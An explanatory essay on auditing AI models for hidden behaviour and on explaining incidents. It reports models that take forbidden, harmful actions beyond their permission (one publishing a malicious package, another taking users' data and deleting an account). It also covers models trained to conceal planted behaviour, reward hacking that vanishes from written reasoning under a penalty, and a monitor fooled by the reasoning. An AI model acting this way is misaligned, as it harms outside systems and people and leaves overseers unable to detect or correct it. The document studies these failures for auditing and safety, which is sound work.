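Each σ gives the size of a pattern, and each uvᵀ is a table built from two lists of numbers. The auditor keeps only the largest pattern and questions the resulting model, hoping that this pattern contains the planted behaviour and the smaller ones contain the training to conceal it. If so, the reduced model should describe its behaviour openly.

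This method succeeded on 85–98% of document-trained models but only 18–38% of conversation-trained ones. These scores are not directly comparable with the original AuditBench results because the investigator was GPT-5 instead of Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers have not confirmed that the patterns separate as they hoped. On a copy of the 2025 game's model, which had 52 planted behaviours, keeping one pattern revealed nothing, while keeping three patterns revealed three of the behaviours and some references to reward models.

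A black-box method can do as well. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* reports that exaggerating the differences between two models' word scores matched the performance of the weight-based method on AuditBench. It also worked without the original model, using a reference model with a safety prompt instead. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use word scores more simply:

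Δ(word) = score in the fine-tuned model − score in the original

Auditors calculate how much fine-tuning raises each word's score at many points in ordinary web text, then count which words most often gain the most. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may give "cake" a higher score even in unrelated text. On models with planted biases, one pass found words related to about a third of the biases.

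Auditors can also compare models using only their outputs. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an agent sent the same prompts to two models and tested possible differences. It was better than an agent with access to only one model at detecting subtle changes, such as answers about 10% longer than usual. It also rarely reported a difference between two identical models, a kind of control that AuditBench lacks. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model comparing outputs did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

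In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) planted known behaviours in hundreds of copies of Llama, then trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that made the copies describe their own behaviour. An agent that could question AuditBench models with the adapter attached succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. After AuditBench's correction, the best earlier tool scored 58.0%, so the adapter's advantage may be very small. On a copy of the 2025 game's model, the adapter revealed 16 of the 52 behaviours but never the objective behind them.

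### Whether auditing behaviour is enough

Defenders of behavioural audits can argue that a model affects people through what it does, whatever happens inside it. A behavioural test also works on any model, including one whose developer won't share its weights. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes testing a model by giving the same prompts to models from other providers, which requires neither internal access nor a known right answer. Casper and colleagues, however, argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit.

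AuditBench partly supports the case for behavioural audits, since its three best tools were all black-box. Access to a model's activations did not by itself make an auditor more successful, and sometimes made it less so. However, much of this may reflect the agents' limited skill. A more capable agent might ignore false leads and make better use of a sparse autoencoder's output.

Black-box audits can miss planted behaviours that appear only under narrow conditions. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only for users who already held extreme views. Under the right conditions, the behaviour appeared in about 70% of test conversations. Five standard black-box techniques found it only when the auditor already knew which politician was involved, and even then none succeeded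 in more than 17% of attempts on any model. Such a narrow behaviour is hard to find for the same reason that an explanation covering very few cases is hard to check.

Lamerton and Roger did not try tools that read activations, so their study does not show whether white-box access would have solved the problem. In another auditing game, researchers trained some models to deliberately underperform. Shenoy and colleagues report that ten methods, including white-box ones, did not reliably identify these models. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditing team classified only one of the five models correctly.

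The evidence is strongest for giving auditors access to training data. In the 2025 game, the teams that had it succeeded and the rest failed. Lamerton and Roger found that a language model could pick out harmful training examples even when they were a small share of the data, though less precisely. These results support Casper and colleagues' broader argument that auditors need access to more than a model's inputs and outputs.

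White-box tools may partly make up for missing training data. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reuses the 2025 game to test a tool that turns activations into readable text. The accompanying paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, reports that agents with this tool beat the baselines and could succeed without the training data.

The choice of access also depends on what the auditor has to establish. AuditBench counts an investigation as successful if the agent names the behaviour, even if it can't explain the cause, so behavioural tests suit that task. Explaining why a model put chocolate in an omelette requires evidence about causes, and the best such evidence in the 2025 game came from changing the model's internal features.

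### Planted and natural faults

A planted fault can be unrealistically easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared models before and after training on one narrow subject. The average change in activations revealed the subject even on the first few words of unrelated text. An agent with this information identified the general purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only converse with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the effect, so a fault that emerged during broad training might leave no such trace.

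Planting can also leave simpler clues. *Believe It or Not* (2025) found that asking models about their "surprising beliefs" effectively exposed planted facts, because of quirks in the documents used to train the models. The auditors in these experiments also know that there is something to find, and each model in AuditBench has exactly one planted behaviour.

Other features make planted faults harder to find. Researchers often train the model to conceal the fault, whereas a model may not conceal an accidental one. The training can also cause side effects that distract the auditor. Google DeepMind tested its comparison agent on a model that another group had trained to assume every user was female. The agent correctly reported that the model wrote shorter answers with less formatting, but missed the assumption about gender. The researchers attributed this miss to the test model rather than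 the agent.

A test model may hardly show its planted behaviour, in which case an auditor who fails to find it has not necessarily made a mistake. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) tested a detection method on seven of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. They used criteria fixed in advance to select models that showed their planted behaviours clearly. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that researchers should also check that a test model keeps its general abilities and produces natural outputs. According to that paper, the 2025 game measured only whether the behaviour was present.

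Kane and colleagues also tested faults that nobody had planted. Their method trains a small fraction of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. If the model already has a hidden tendency towards that behaviour, it should learn from fewer weights. They measure this with a ratio:

R = behaviour score after training a fraction of the weights ÷ score after training all of them

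An earlier large-scale search found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours. The method therefore identified the naturally occurring fault without needing a prompt that triggered it. But the auditor has to suspect a particular behaviour first, and Kane and colleagues have not compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

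## Explaining what frontier models did

The auditors in these games had to discover a model's hidden behaviour. After a real incident, investigators usually know what the model did and have to explain why. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security test. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the company had to work out whether that explained its actions.

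Investigators have two main sources for explaining what a frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time) did: the reasoning it usually writes out before it acts or answers, and its internal activity, which its developer can examine. Either source can lead to a plausible but wrong explanation.

### The hint test

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is not a log of its calculations. The model generates it like any other text, and something that never appears in it can still determine the answer. Researchers check for this with a hint test:

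1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a clue added, such as a note that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases where the answer changes to C.
4. Check whether the written reasoning mentions the clue.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) measured how often a model's reasoning mentions a clue that changed its answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the clue in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now several generations old, so these figures are weak evidence about current ones.

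The hint test has a ground truth because the researchers planted the clue. A second auditor can repeat it with black-box access if the developer shows the full reasoning, not just a summary. The auditor should also ask each question several times without the clue, since some answers change by chance.

Written reasoning can still be useful when a model's score is low. A model can copy an answer from a note without writing anything, but planning a break-in takes many steps, and the model may need to write some of them down. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues therefore use other tests alongside interventions like the hint. Some check whether the reasoning reveals the process behind an answer, and others whether it reveals a property of the result, such as cheating. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring written reasoning can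 detect misbehaviour far better than watching only actions and outputs. But text that is enough for a monitor to raise an alarm may not identify the real cause, which an explanation has to do.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper with authors from several leading AI companies, called readable reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity" for safety. OpenAI finds models' reasoning generally easy to monitor today but warns that this may not last. Google DeepMind's alignment researchers are also preparing to lose this source of evidence, according to *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), by testing how well models can act stealthily when nobody can read their reasoning.

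Some models can control what they write while reasoning, which is worrying. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at this than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark for this ability did not yet exist.

### Google's accidental penalty

In October 2026 Google described a training run that penalised reward hacking, which means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. The penalty also accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Cheng quotes the passage describing this from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

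| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the solutions (start = 100) | 100 | 126 |
| Words about hacking in the reasoning (start = 100) | 100 | 39 |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |

An auditor who counted only the words would have concluded from the 61% fall that the penalty worked, although hacking had apparently increased. The model seems to have learned to avoid the penalty by writing about its shortcuts less rather than by taking fewer of them.

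Openly discussed hacks also declined by less than the 61% suggests. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, in line with the signs in the solutions, then every 100 hacks at the start (about 89 open and 11 silent) would have become 126 by the end (about 80 open and 46 silent). Open hacks would have fallen by only about 10%, while silent ones would have roughly quadrupled. The model probably also used fewer telltale words when it mentioned a hack.

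In a comparable control run at Google, where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the amount of writing about hacks stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop writing about hacks. But the run was small and not part of any production model, and outsiders lack the data to check the figures.

### Turning activations into words

A model that leaves something out of its reasoning may still represent it in its activations. The logit lens, one of the white-box tools in AuditBench, turns activations into words, and newer tools try to do this more accurately.

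The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses a fixed rule to turn a layer's activations into word scores. The rule is an average, taken over many positions in many texts, of slopes that describe how small changes in those activations would affect the model's later calculations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are noisy enough to spoil the average. Their J++ lens sorts the activations into clusters, calculates slopes for each cluster, and mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, it found intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens did.

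Anthropic's template lens, or T-lens, measures how closely a new activation resembles the average activation just before a given word. For "perhaps", it computes that average from the places where the word appears in a large collection of texts.

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) converts an activation into a paragraph of ordinary text, then converts the text back into an activation. As with other autoencoders, training rewards a close match with the original, so the text has to carry information about the activation.

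A close match still does not show that every phrase in the explanation is true. For example, an NLA might describe an activation as "a real payment page with a button for one dollar". The reconstruction could be good because the payment page and the button account for most of the activation, even if the NLA made up the word "real". An auditor could delete that word and see whether the reconstruction gets worse. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of this kind of work, objects that nobody can trace an explanation to the part of the activation that produced it, and that the tool can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to detect.

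Researchers can also test these tools on behaviour they have deliberately planted in a model, as Anthropic did in its 2025 auditing game, or check whether two different tools agree. Passing either test doesn't guarantee that a particular reading from a new incident is right. Anthropic acknowledges that NLAs can make things up, but considers it meaningful evidence when an NLA and the T-lens identify similar concepts.

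### The attack through a software repository

The most detailed public investigation of a frontier model's actions concerns four incidents during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret piece of text. The instructions stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

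Claude Mythos 5 found a way onto the internet early in a session of nearly 1,900 actions. It read that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a software package that did not yet exist on PyPI, Python's main public package repository. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name, and succeeded after trying many email providers and looking for a phone number. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's live database.

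Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) gave a first account of three of the incidents. Anthropic treated them as closer to operational failures and thought the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation about six weeks later, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It now thinks Claude Mythos 5 interpreted evidence in a biased way and was reckless. It also writes that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on the model's own statements.

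### Whether the stated belief explained the actions

Anthropic first tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could recognise signs of the real internet. It showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, and they classified 79% of the pieces as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly identified the evidence as real in only 1% of cases, attributed it to a simulation in 72%, and did not address the question in 27%.

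Part of this gap may be reasonable, because the model in the incident had read instructions that ruled out internet access and the separate copies had not. But those instructions don't easily explain why, over hundreds of actions, the model kept discounting the evidence. It even treated the security scanners that installed its package as actors in the exercise.

The investigators also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. It acknowledged this in up to 88% of answers just after it committed to the malicious package, but in only about 15% by action 250. The wording of the question also mattered. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when told that its answer was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. A second auditor who asked at a different point or in different words could therefore attribute a different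 belief to the model.

The best evidence comes from replays, in which Anthropic went back to a chosen point, edited what the model had just seen, and let it continue. These are the results from action 67, where the model was about to commit to its plan.

| Edit to the transcript | Reasoning said the target might be real | Continued with actions outside the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
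| Signs that the internet was simulated | Almost never | About 45% |
| Signs that the internet was real | 88% | About 45% |

If the model's belief that it was in a simulation had driven the attack, weakening that belief should have reduced the attack. Doing so had no clear effect, so the model's stated reason failed the test. The test works like resubmitting a loan application with less debt to see whether the decision changes.

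Further replays complicate that conclusion. When Anthropic added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Claude Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it. So the distinction between real and simulated did affect the model's behaviour. It may have been willing to continue as long as it could find some reason to call the target simulated. That willingness would fit Anthropic's charge of recklessness at least as well as a hidden belief that the internet was real would.

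Momentum also seems to have contributed. A reminder to stay within the exercise stopped the model in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model took three turns in between.

### What the internal readings added

Anthropic used the T-lens and NLAs to look for doubts the model had not written down. Where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, the T-lens showed words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of positions, compared with 8.2% in matched text. NLAs produced a "this is real" signal for 44 of the 234 actions (19%) where the reasoning referred to a simulation.

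Anthropic calls this evidence weak. The word "real" may also come from the language model that an NLA uses to write its descriptions, rather than from a doubt in the model under investigation. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 that saw the evidence in isolation usually concluded that it was real, so an NLA that picked up details of a payment page or a database might add the word for the same reason. One way to check would be to run the NLA on equally realistic pages from a simulation and count how often its descriptions call them real.

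The investigators also looked for signs of rationalisation in 2,430 answers where the model had described its actions as harmless. They counted a signal as stable only if it appeared at 10 or more tokens in at least three of five NLA runs. Only 103 answers (4%) met this sensible repeatability rule. Even these may not show rationalisation, because the model was writing an argument for continuing, and the NLA output "building a justification for continuing" may simply describe that text.

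### Two other models, two other explanations

The same methods gave a clearer answer for Claude Opus 4.7. While looking for its fictional target, the model found a real company with almost the same name. It then downloaded users' data and deleted an account. In its reasoning, it acknowledged that the company was real but treated the attack as part of the exercise. Anthropic edited the transcript to see what would stop the model.

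| Edit to the transcript | Continued to interact with the real company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| Banner stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| Instruction from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

In most of the interactions that continued after the banner, the model only read data. Its behaviour depended on whether it had permission, as its stated reason implied, and hardly changed with further proof that the company was real. Its written reasoning therefore explained the attack fairly well, although the model wrongly assumed it had permission and almost never questioned that assumption.

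The investigators also asked Claude Opus 4.7 who had authorised it to access a real company's system, and each time it conceded that nobody had. This is weaker evidence about its original reasoning than the replays, because the question strongly suggests the answer.

An unreleased research model attacked outside systems after its own target shut down. It eventually recognised the name of a real company and stopped. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of stopping in each further block of ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued much longer. An auditor with only the original transcript would not see this, and might conclude that the model backs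 off once it knows a target is real.

Even Claude Mythos 5 continued outside the exercise less than half the time when replayed from action 67 without edits. Replaying a transcript is therefore a basic repeatability check for any explanation of a single incident.

Written reasoning also affected whether a monitor would have caught these attacks. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Claude Mythos 5's actions, because talk of a simulation in the reasoning led it to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%. With the research model, however, the monitor flagged nothing unless it had access to the reasoning, so a careful auditor would run such a monitor both with and without it.

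### The search for a cause in training

Explaining why Claude Mythos 5 reasoned this way proved harder than showing that it did. Anthropic found no single root cause, but says one plausible contributor is that the released version was trained without tasks that were impossible to complete legitimately. In those tasks, the model could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic had also trained a version with them, but it suspected that they made the model lazy, and its employees found the version without them more usable.

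Anthropic later took a copy of the model from partway through training and trained it further on a wider range of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, the copy's average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 to 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released model. This supports the idea that more of this training would have helped, but it does not show how much difference the tasks Anthropic originally left out would have made, because the later set was broader.

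A language model acting as grader produced these scores and many of the investigation's other figures. Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, because a grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions.

### The dispute over complete explanations

An investigation like this tests particular claims about a model without explaining how the whole model works. Researchers disagree about whether they should still aim for a complete explanation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the goal to a brain scan for AI in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, and hoped that interpretability methods could reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

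In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had changed course over the past year. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering towards specific safety problems, with progress measured on tasks that give clear feedback. The team's leader, Neel Nanda, had already given up on ambitious reverse-engineering. Wiblin reports that he thinks the field's most ambitious vision is probably dead and sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* presents the new approach as a way to address safety problems on today's models.

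Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, one result of this approach, traces most of Gemini's safety-related behaviour to its initial training on large amounts of text and to later training on example responses. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, seems to matter less. A developer can use this finding when fixing a fault, without knowing which neurons are involved.

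Anthropic's interpretability team has also worked on the J-lens and the J++ lens, tools that pick out particular concepts from a model's activations but are not meant to explain how the whole network works.

Critics think pragmatic researchers give up too early. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that pragmatic researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model but must compete with black-box methods that avoid it, so the projects that survive may be the ones that score well rather than the ones that increase understanding.

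### Who could repeat the investigation

Anthropic has published the full Claude Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check some of the company's claims. For example, a reader could count how often the reasoning mentions a simulation and see whether the quotations are representative. Outsiders can reproduce much less of the evidence about causes.

| Evidence | What a second auditor needs |
|---|---|
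| Claude Mythos 5's actions and written reasoning | The public transcript |
| Judgments by automated graders | The transcript, the grader and its instructions |
| Follow-up questions and edited replays | The transcript and the same version of the model |
| T-lens and NLA readings | The model's activations and Anthropic's tools |

Ordinary customers would struggle to run the replays even on a similar model. The safeguards on several of Anthropic's public models stop the session within the first 7,000 tokens of these transcripts, because the transcripts contain instructions to carry out a cyberattack. A replay on a different model would also test that model's behavior rather than the original's. When Anthropic tried the Claude Mythos 5 transcript on Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5 declined to continue every time, while Claude Mythos 5 declined about 23% of the time.

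Anthropic has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to allow as much time as METR needs. The public description of the agreement does not mention access to the models' parameters or activations. METR would need that access to check the internal readings itself.

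The agreement has already helped correct the record. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident. The company found the transcripts of that incident while gathering material for METR, then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Outside access to other companies' models is also increasing, though not always to explain what the models did. Parts of Google's Gemini 4 Argon report cover independent external testing, including tests of the risks of cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Such tests can show what a model is capable of without explaining a particular action.

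Researchers can check the tools on open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey have released the code for the J++ lens, the finished lenses and an interactive demonstration on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba. Other teams can repeat those readings or look for cases where they fail, but they cannot assume that a lens will be equally accurate on Claude Mythos 5.

Developers could allow more checking without sharing their models. Amsterdam could not share its welfare data, so the city ran reporters' tests on the data for them. An AI company could similarly replay edited transcripts through its model for an outside auditor, who would choose the edits and the number of replays and receive every result. The company would have to keep the exact version of the model that caused the incident, and the auditor would still have to trust that the company had used it.
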